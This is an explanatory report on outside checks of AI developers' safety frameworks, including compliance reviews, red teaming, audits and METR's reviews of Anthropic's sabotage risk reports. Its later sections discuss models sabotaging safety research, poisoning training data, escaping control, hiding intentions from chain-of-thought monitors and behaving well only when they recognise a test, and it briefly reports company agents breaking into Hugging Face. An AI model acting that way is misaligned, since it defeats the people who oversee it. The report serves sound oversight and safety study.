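# External Review of AI Developers' Safety Frameworks and Independent Red Teaming

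## Safety frameworks and the kinds of outside check

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks. These policies set out which severe risks a company tests its models for, which levels of danger count as thresholds, and what the company will do when a model reaches one. The same company usually runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outside checks are a response to that arrangement. Some outsiders read the company's documents and question its staff, while others test or attack the models and their safeguards directly.

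### What a framework contains

In its 2025 report *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December of that year. The frameworks mostly share a structure. They start from risk domains, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Nine of the twelve companies then set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections. The companies promise to test whether a model has reached a threshold, and seven of them promise elicitation, which means trying to draw out the model's full ability so that a test does not understate it. All twelve describe safeguards against misuse of a released model, and eleven describe security for the model's weights, the learned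 numbers that would let a thief run a copy. Nine companies say when they would halt a release, and eight say when they would halt development.

All twelve companies promise safeguards and some form of oversight, but five make no promise about elicitation. Without it, a model can score below a threshold because testers didn't try hard enough to bring out its capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each of the three domains has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry, for example, when it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI requires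 safeguards before releasing a model that reaches High. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release. These decisions stay within OpenAI and its board, with an internal Safety Advisory Group recommending safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepting or rejecting the advice, and a board committee overseeing the decision.

### One commitment, from tripwire to safeguard

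The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through a single promise about weapons of mass destruction. The "if", or tripwire, is that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in a form that reliably keeps determined people from getting such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy nor keep the model, which probably means pausing development as the tripwire comes near.

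The ideal test for the tripwire would give untrained people the model and basic equipment, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the usual method in 2024. Answering such questions is easier than building the weapon, so a model that fails probably cannot help with the real task, but a model that passes may not be able to either. The Carnegie Endowment primer therefore suggests a buffer, with the developer bringing in the safeguards once tests indicate that the tripwire is near. Even a failed test is reassuring only if the testers worked hard to draw out the model's abilities, since a better prompt or extra tools might have let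 it pass.

As safeguards, the developer might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use AI to monitor for them, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge altogether. In the primer, a red team, perhaps from outside the company, judges whether these safeguards are enough. It approves them only if it tries and fails to get dangerous behaviour out of the model.

### Why it is hard to see whether a developer keeps its word

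Most of what the public learns about such a promise comes from the system card, the report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found that system cards often give little detail on how the developer got its results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad one. They also accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of these details confidential. Confidentiality seems justified for the weapons commitment, where a full account of how a filter fails would help the people the developer wants to stop, so publishing more cannot solve the whole problem.

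*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in knowledge between the people who carry out a safety framework and practically everyone else, including the company's own senior managers, board and employees on other projects.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and found some lapses. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal, and it may well have been. But weak elicitation can make a model score below a threshold it is capable of reaching, and outsiders would probably not have learned of the problem if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

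In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The April 2025 text of its safety framework has a guideline to halt further development in that situation until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused the Astra work that fell short of them. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models. OpenAI added that some Astra training already met the new requirements, while many other workloads remained paused.

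Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and on what standard the company had written down before it let any Astra work continue. The two announcements don't give enough information to settle either point.

### Five checks on one promise

Suppose a developer adopts the weapons commitment, tests a new model, and finds it close to the tripwire. The developer adds refusal training and an input filter, then releases the model. Five kinds of outside check could follow.

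A compliance review establishes whether the developer did what its framework promises. The reviewer would check whether the tests took place before the release, whether the people with the power to stop the release saw the results, and whether the promised security actually protected the model weights. The reviewer takes the tripwire as written, so a developer could keep every promise in a poor framework and still release a dangerous model.

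An adequacy review assesses whether a framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. A reviewer might ask whether a "substantial chance" of success is too high a bar for a weapon that could kill thousands, or whether a commitment about terrorist groups leaves out other likely thieves. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A compliance reviewer would apply the narrower standard from then on, but an adequacy reviewer would have to ask whether it was still enough.

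Both reviews can take the form of a document review, in which outsiders examine written claims and records, often with questions to staff, but run no new tests of the model. Neither can independently establish what the model can do. That requires a third-party evaluation, in which outsiders measure a model's abilities or tendencies themselves. For the weapons commitment, the evaluation would test the "if" condition by measuring how close the model is to being a competent adviser. An evaluator might find the model well past the tripwire when the company's own tests had placed it just short.

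Red teaming is the adversarial form of evaluation. Outsiders choose their own methods and try to make a model or safeguard fail. Here they test the "then" by checking whether a determined person can still get the advice despite the refusals and the filter. One clear success shows that the safeguard falls short of the promise. Repeated failures are harder to interpret, because they depend on the attackers' skill and how much time they had.

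An audit is the most formal of the five checks. Brundage and colleagues define an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous outside verification of the company's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An auditor of the weapons commitment might use the other four checks as evidence, and would report whether a regulator, insurer or customer can rely on the developer's claim to have the risk under control. Homewood and colleagues use "review" only for checks against a company's own voluntary policy. They say that audits usually involve more standardised procedures and give more assurance, meaning justified confidence for those who rely on the result.

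An audit needs a settled standard, but evaluators told NPR in September 2026 that no standard yet governed how they work with AI companies. People also use the word "audit" loosely. The Russian-language news report *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026) applies it to an OpenAI plan that covers checking the company's written safety arguments, attacking its safeguards, examining its capability tests and investigating serious incidents. Only the details of an engagement show which question the outsider can answer.

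### Who does the checking

The field is small, and a few names recur.

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, evaluates models before release, reviews developers' written risk arguments and red-teams their internal monitoring.
- Apollo Research studies whether models might covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would catch it.
- Transluce is a research nonprofit that evaluates models for safety risks. Its work at OpenAI is to look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations, the tests of whether a model behaves as intended.
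- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works on standards for auditing AI developers. Miles Brundage, first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is based there.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models and red-teams safeguards, including OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it evaluates the company's models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology under a voluntary agreement, and has red-teamed its agent products.

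### From early tests to the demand of 2026

Outside testing is slightly older than the frameworks. In early 2023 OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, early access to GPT-4 so that the centre's staff could look for signs of power-seeking behaviour. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the exercise. The centre's evaluation team also tested Anthropic's Claude, according to METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023). That team became METR in December 2023.

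By then METR had proposed the idea of a safety framework, and Anthropic had published the first one, on September 19, 2023. Its original form was close to the if-then model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic defined capability levels, attached required protections to each, and pledged to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind had a detailed framework by the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

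At Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in early 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) is much weaker on outside checks. The companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them. This commitment covers evaluation, adequacy review and compliance review, but a company could meet it by explaining that it used none of these checks.

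The frameworks have also changed considerably since. Anthropic completely rewrote its framework in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, so anyone reviewing compliance must first establish which version applied at the time. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have based regulation on the frameworks.

A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its current models pose. The first published outside review of one appeared in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's deployed models carried a very low risk of contributing to catastrophe by acting on their own, and METR (2025) broadly agreed in its review. Anthropic presented the exercise as practice for possible future obligations. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a section on external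 review of risk reports.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and other developers disclosed incidents of their own. Demand for outside checks rose quickly. In September the heads of leading AI companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The same month, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would supply embedded assessors, reviewers who work inside a developer for a period with access to its systems and staff. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will see some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Critics quoted in Mother Jones'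 *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised two months earlier.

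## How a reviewer checks whether a company follows its framework

A compliance reviewer has to turn a general policy into questions with definite answers. Homewood and colleagues describe how this could work at an AI company, drawing on practice in finance and technology. The reviewer first lists the company's commitments and turns each into an objective, a concrete outcome that must hold if the company has kept the commitment. Each objective has several controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that affect risk and that a reviewer can mark as done or not done. The reviewer gathers evidence, tests a random sample of the controls under each objective, and reports any deviations and remaining uncertainty.

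The company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls and has to put them into practice before the review starts. This makes the review manageable, but it also lets the company choose much of what the reviewer will test. A careful reviewer would therefore check the original framework for promises that have no matching control.

### One commitment as a checklist

Some frameworks rely on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The argument can go out of date. For example, a developer might release a model because its filter blocks requests for help with weapons, then learn a month later that users can bypass the filter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google DeepMind's promise, in version 2.0 of its framework, to update the safety case through red teaming and revisions to its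 threat models (its accounts of how a model could lead to harm).

Homewood and colleagues use a similar commitment as their mock example. The objective is to keep the safety case accurate after release, and they list five controls for meeting that objective. For illustration, the table adds the evidence a reviewer might ask for and the question that would remain after a "yes".

| Control | Evidence to ask for | What a "yes" leaves open |
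|---|---|---|
| Two team members serve as safety-case monitors | Names, duties and dates of appointment | Whether they have time to do the job |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | The protocol, and tickets from real incidents | Whether staff recognise a serious incident |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | A sample of reports and what happened to each | Whether users notice the problems that matter |
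| The company reviews its threat model every quarter | Four dated reviews | Whether the revised model is right |
| Staff meet to check the safety case after each release | Release dates set against meeting notes | Whether the meeting changed anything |

Suppose the company made twelve releases in a year, its staff met after eleven of them, and the reviewer reports one lapse. The lapse is much more serious if the missed meeting followed the year's most capable model than if it followed a small update, so a useful report would name the release and explain what happened instead of the meeting.

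A company could also pass all five controls and still have an inaccurate safety case. For example, staff might hold every meeting and approve the same outdated argument each time. The controls make accuracy more likely, but a reviewer has to examine the argument itself to know whether it is correct.

### What each kind of evidence can support

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's evidence into four tiers: structural, procedural, operational and technical.

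Structural evidence, such as organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from management and interviews with executives, describes how a company intends to govern itself. From this evidence alone, a reviewer could conclude that two named people hold the job of safety-case monitor and that the board discussed their work, but not that either of them had ever opened the safety case.

Procedural evidence consists of the instructions that staff receive and the paperwork they produce while following them, such as internal reports, approval emails and request tickets. It also includes interviews with the people who run each process. A reviewer can pick a release, look for notes of its check-in meeting, and see who approved the revised safety case. This is enough to find a missing step, but it works less well when staff recorded a step without really carrying it out, because the people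 who write the records benefit if the records look complete.

To gather operational evidence, the reviewer may interview the staff who do the work every day, sit in on meetings, read message threads, or follow one task from start to finish. An on-call engineer might mention, for example, that everyone skips the escalation protocol at weekends because it takes too long. No process document would contain that, and executives may not know it.

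Technical evidence comes from the model and the systems around it, and includes evaluation results, monitoring dashboards, system logs and the reviewer's own tests. A reviewer could stage a mock incident to see whether the alert reaches the engineer, or compare the safety case's claims about a filter with data from the filter. Homewood and colleagues expect this tier to give the most assurance. It also creates the greatest security risk, and some tests need expertise or computing power that a reviewer may not have. A reviewer's own tests of the model are also third-party evaluation.

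The tiers are most useful together, because a reviewer can check one source against another. For example, the meeting notes might record a thorough discussion that two attendees remember as a five-minute call, and a reviewer who relied on either source alone would miss the discrepancy.

Homewood and colleagues suggest using only structural evidence for a minimal review, adding procedural evidence and staff interviews for a more ambitious one, and using all four tiers of evidence for a comprehensive one. They think a leading company could manage either of the two smaller versions for its first review. The minimal version would reveal if a company had never appointed anyone to do the work, but it would miss most other failures. It also gives the reviewer too little detail to assess a list of controls.

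### Grades, controls and maturity levels

A reviewer could skip the controls and grade Google DeepMind directly against its sentence, perhaps as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This takes little work, and outsiders can easily match the grade to the promise. But the grade would depend heavily on the reviewer, because the sentence does not specify how often the company must update a safety case. One reviewer might be satisfied with a single revision after a single red-teaming exercise, while another might expect a revision after every release.

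Controls settle most of these questions in advance. They also give the company something specific to fix, since a finding of "no meeting after the March release" is easier to act on than "partially compliant". But the company has to pay someone to write the controls, and a fixed list written in January may leave out a risk that appears in June.

Homewood and colleagues also consider a process maturity scale, which measures how well established a process is. They adapt one from the Institute of Internal Auditors to a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous levels of ability:

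1. The company does little or no forecasting.
2. It repeats its forecasts on a regular cycle, and managers sometimes use them.
3. Staff follow a complete written process consistently, and the forecasts feed fully into management decisions.
4. The company tracks how accurate the forecasts were and brings in outside feedback.
5. Its forecasts consistently match the standard of the best human forecasters, and a reviewer can reproduce the scores.

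The company sets a target, often level three, and complies if it reaches that level.

Unlike a yes-or-no control, a scale like this can distinguish a meeting that improves the safety case from one that staff hold out of habit. But Homewood and colleagues think using one probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the company has to define several levels when compliance needs only one. A good average can also hide a serious exception. For example, a company might reach level three by running a consistent process all year, but abandon it before its most important release. Controls seem better for checking only whether a company kept a promise.

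### How much a sample can show

Some controls operate too often for a reviewer to check every instance. Suppose an engineer must record a decision on every serious user report within a day. If engineers fail to do so for a fraction *p* of reports, and the reviewer picks *n* reports at random from a large number, the chance that all *n* meet the requirement is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one lapse is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

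| How often the control lapses | Random checks | Chance of finding at least one lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 25 | about 72% |
| 5% of the time | 59 | about 95% |
| 1% of the time | 25 | about 22% |
| 1% of the time | 299 | about 95% |

Twenty-five clean records are limited evidence that staff reliably meet the deadline. If staff missed it for 11% of reports, a reviewer would still draw 25 clean ones about one time in twenty. An 11% failure rate could be intolerable for a control that guards against a catastrophe.

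The calculation also assumes that the reviewer chooses records at random, that the records are complete, and that the entries are honest. If the company chooses the records, it can pick good examples. The reviewer cannot sample a report that nobody logged, and a decision written a week late and backdated will count as a pass. When any of these assumptions fails, the company's practice will usually look better than it is.

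The formula also gives every lapse the same weight, though ignoring a report that a safeguard has failed is more dangerous than answering a routine report a few hours late. Many of the most important controls operate only a few times a year, so the reviewer should check every instance, including all four quarterly threat-model reviews and every major release. Random sampling makes sense for routine work, where there are hundreds or thousands of occasions and no obvious reason to look at one before another.

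### Promises that are hard to break

Before anyone can write a control, they have to know what the promise requires. A dispute about OpenAI in February 2026 shows that this can be difficult. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the model's safety report, OpenAI described it as the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards", although the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold.

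Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released a model. The group said the framework required safeguards against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires the extra safeguards only if a model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work on its own for long periods. But OpenAI also called the wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify its meaning in the safety report released with the model.

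Each reading requires the reviewer to check something different. If the Midas Project is right, the reviewer only has to check whether the safeguards were running on the release date. If OpenAI is right, the reviewer must first establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* points out that OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure this. A reviewer who accepted OpenAI's reading might therefore be unable to determine whether the condition was met.

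Internal documents from before the release would probably be the best evidence. If OpenAI's staff had planned around the narrower reading for months, the company's explanation would be much more convincing than if that reading first appeared after the safeguards were late. If the documents do not settle the question, the reviewer can report being unable to determine compliance. Homewood and colleagues allow for that result and suggest that reviewers list every commitment that needs a clearer definition. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for large-scale use inside the company.

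Some commitments are worded so loosely that a company cannot break them. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions about a model. Anthropic could have complied without consulting anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with a condition that triggers the consultation. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use similar language even for pausing development.

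In its current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. A reviewer could check both promises quickly. Anthropic also promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards described in the risk report, or else to track and report noteworthy changes. This promise would be harder to check, because the reviewer would need to know what staff were doing and decide which departures were noteworthy. Anthropic states that the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public plan for improving safety, are not hard commitments.

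A conditional promise can also be hard to check. GovAI describes a rule that if Anthropic decides to go ahead with a model partly because competitors' models already create similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. A reviewer could use minutes to check whether they approved it. It is much harder to establish whether the comparison with competitors influenced the decision, especially if the people who made the decision would prefer to avoid the extra approval.

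About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to review whether it followed the framework's main procedural commitments. The clause governing this review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the review could confirm that a risk report came out on time and that the right people approved it, but not that the report's conclusions were sound.

### Frameworks that change between reviews

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the company's earlier promise about safety cases with a statement that they "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" (monitoring of models after release). A reviewer who found no red teaming and no updates would have reported a deviation under version 2.0, but under version 3.0 the company could comply by looking at its monitoring data and deciding that no update was necessary.

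Stelling and colleagues found a similar change at xAI. In February 2025 the company committed to outside red teaming of its safeguards and wrote that it "would" take various steps. By August it had dropped the red-teaming commitment and changed "would" to "may" in many places. The companies may have had good reasons, and their internal practice may not have changed. But neither Google DeepMind nor xAI explained these changes in a change log, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were correcting their frameworks or backing away from their commitments.

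A change log, such as the one Anthropic publishes, helps but does not remove the problem. After finishing evaluations three days late in 2024, Anthropic extended the deadline from three months to six, explaining that a tight deadline led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That explanation is plausible, and the longer interval may well have been an improvement, but the company still responded to a missed deadline by loosening it.

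Frequent revisions also complicate the reviewer's job. A review of Anthropic for the twelve months to the end of July 2026 would have to apply six versions of the framework. Most of the edits were small, but a few words can determine whether the company complied. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* accuses the company of breaking version 3.0 after it began using a new model, Claude Mythos, internally. According to the post, that version appeared to require Anthropic to publish a discussion of the model's risks within 30 days. The post also argues that Anthropic's early release to a small group of customers might have counted as a public deployment, which would have triggered the requirement immediately. Anthropic revised these rules in May, in version 3.3, but a compliance reviewer would have to ignore the revision and decide what "public" meant in the earlier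 text.

### What staff leave out

Interviews can reveal problems that a company's documents don't show, but only if staff speak openly. Homewood and colleagues give several reasons why they might not. Employees may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, believe that nothing will change if they speak, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Speaking openly can also create legal risk for the company, because a record that it knew about a harm and failed to respond could support a negligence claim.

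Employees who share a financial incentive may all stay silent about problems. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share the reward. At an AI company, that reward could be a successful release or a rising share price. Employees who know that a reviewer will read their messages may also move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no record. If both happen, the reviewer loses part of the interview evidence and part of the written record, and even a random sample of the remaining messages would be misleading.

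Employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management. Studies of other workplaces also suggest that people perform better when they expect an audit, though the improvement may not last. If the review happens every March, staff can follow the rules carefully only in March. Homewood and colleagues note that a company could tie reviews to major releases instead, so that staff are most careful when the risk is highest. But problems might then go unnoticed during a long gap between releases, and companies would probably resist a review that could delay a launch.

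A company can get more honest answers by offering anonymous surveys and private interviews, protecting people who report problems, and explaining exactly what its confidentiality agreements allow. Anthropic's framework lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, gives them a choice of recipients, and requires quarterly updates to the board. A reviewer could compare those reports with what staff mention in interviews. A year without any reports could mean that nobody broke the rules or that staff didn't feel safe enough to complain.

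### Scoring the published text

A reviewer can rate a framework from its published text without the company's cooperation. Stelling and colleagues did this for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company received 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

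In the study's 2026 revision, overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion would score 54%. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that much stronger commitments are feasible, but accept that a provision that works at one company may not work at another.

Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest at 50%. On external audit, the Emirati company G42 scored 90% for promising a yearly outside check of whether it follows its framework. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write that framework. Anthropic, whose yearly review is limited to procedure, scored 75%. OpenAI scored 50% because it promised outside checks of its security and safeguards but no audit of whether it follows the framework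 as a whole. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each scored 10%. All twelve companies scored zero on a separate criterion because none promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

All of these scores measure what companies promised, and the study acknowledges that their conduct may differ. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card. A company can also score well for having a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high, and it gets no credit for careful work that it never wrote into its framework.

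According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind complained that an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings left out some of the company's safety work. Meta had just overtaken Google DeepMind, whose score had been twice Meta's in October 2024. In 2024 SaferAI considered everything the companies had published, but by 2025 it read only their frameworks, so some of Meta's rise may come from the change in method.

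Such ratings are probably most useful as preparation for a compliance review, because the clauses marked down for discretionary language are often the ones for which a reviewer will struggle to write a control.

They also go out of date quickly. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, a broader rating by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. No company scored above a C+, and the evaluators concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments.

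In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. The company still calls the Preparedness Framework its foundation, so a reviewer would have to find out which document contains each promise and whether the two documents are consistent.

Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. The new version drops the company's pledge to pause unilaterally, which would presumably lower its score. However, outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports may now publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how the company treated them during the review. Anthropic's zero for non-interference therefore seems out of date, at least for reviews of its risk reports.

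## What outside reviews of risk reports have found

To check a risk report's conclusion, a reviewer has to read the argument, judge whether the evidence supports it, and ask the company about anything that seems to be missing. METR published five such reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, all of reports by Anthropic. Each time, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. It was more critical of how Anthropic had reached that conclusion, and in one case it found the report's evidence inadequate.

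### October 2025: could Claude Opus 4 commit sabotage?

Anthropic's pilot report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and against its developer's intentions, and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, including a model quietly doing bad work on safety research, hiding a flaw in code, poisoning a later model's training data, or copying itself out of the company's control.

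Anthropic supported the conclusion that the risk was very low with three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that the review took about ten weeks. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft and the planned redactions. It also shared a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to determine that Opus 4 was below one of its autonomy thresholds. The METR team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and ask Apollo Research what it had seen when testing an early version of the model.

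### The assurance checklist

METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that METR expected its analysis to depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer. METR had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.

Several items concern hidden abilities, including the assumptions that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently lower its scores on dangerous tasks, and that no special tool or prompt unlocked abilities METR didn't know about. Other items concern the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. For example, METR wanted to confirm that training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception. METR also asked whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly on an evaluation at any point in training, and whether Anthropic had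 monitoring that should have caught this.

An outsider can't establish most of these facts by testing the finished model, so METR looked for ways to catch wrong answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's responses, so that anyone who noticed an error could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not read the responses, to compare their accounts with the company's. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was not substantially inconsistent with the checklist.

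Anthropic's answers are confidential. The public can read METR's questions but cannot see which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

### A follow-up question changes the report

Anthropic indicated in its checklist responses that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

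The correction matters because Anthropic relied partly on the model's written reasoning to detect bad behaviour. If training penalises a model for writing about misconduct, the model may learn to leave the misconduct out of its reasoning while still engaging in it. Anyone monitoring that reasoning would then wrongly conclude that the model's behaviour had improved.

Anthropic may well have believed its first answer, and the follow-up question was useful because it led someone to look for the problem. Several items on the checklist cover only "known" problems, so a company that has never looked for a problem can honestly say it knows of none.

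METR had less success checking Anthropic's estimate of effective compute, the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. Anthropic used the estimate as part of its evidence to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic explained some of its method and later shared more, but METR could not directly verify the estimate. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own collection of misbehaviour examples, but dropped the idea because the examples did not closely match the behaviour that Anthropic was monitoring for.

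### What METR still disputed

METR graded each issue as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, while a critical one is likely to affect the report's main conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The drop doesn't show exactly how many issues Anthropic corrected, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had settled some of the old ones by answering questions. But the report improved before the public saw it, and METR found no critical issues in the final version.

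Two of the three remaining significant issues are about whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic argued that to do so, the model would have to devise a strategy without writing anything down, which seemed very unlikely. METR thought a model might not need a strategy to keep quiet about a goal. It could do so by something like instinct, or learn the habit in training, especially if training had put pressure on its reasoning.

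The same objection weakened the evidence from Anthropic's alignment tests. If Opus 4 could recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing, it might behave well only because it recognised the test, and its chain of thought would not show this.

The last significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison training data. METR pointed out that current systems might conceivably be capable of such sabotage if a company took no precautions.

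METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on all nine kinds of sabotage, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for concern. That seems reasonable for Opus 4, but the argument weakens as models become more capable. METR advised Anthropic to develop ways to establish an upper bound on a model's abilities once it could do tasks that take people tens or hundreds of hours.

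### March 2026: one model, two versions of the report

METR reviewed the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic completed on February 11, as well as a revised version that METR received on March 3. It published both reviews but recommends the one of the February version, because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

For the 2025 pilot, METR had published only its review of the corrected report, and a footnote gave the number of earlier issues. Readers could tell that Anthropic had fixed some problems but could not find a full account of them. With two reviews, readers can see how strong the argument was before METR criticised it. An outside review is partly a test of the company's own judgement, which readers can assess better when they know how much outside help the report needed.

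In its review of the February text, METR (2026) writes that Anthropic let it read five passages withheld from the public version. In its review of the March text, METR (2026) writes that Anthropic shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR also used its own measurements of Opus 4.6 and some preliminary results from unreleased evaluations.

Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR agreed, but thought that several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was again about the alignment assessment, which the model might have recognised as a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that Anthropic could have missed other similar behaviour.

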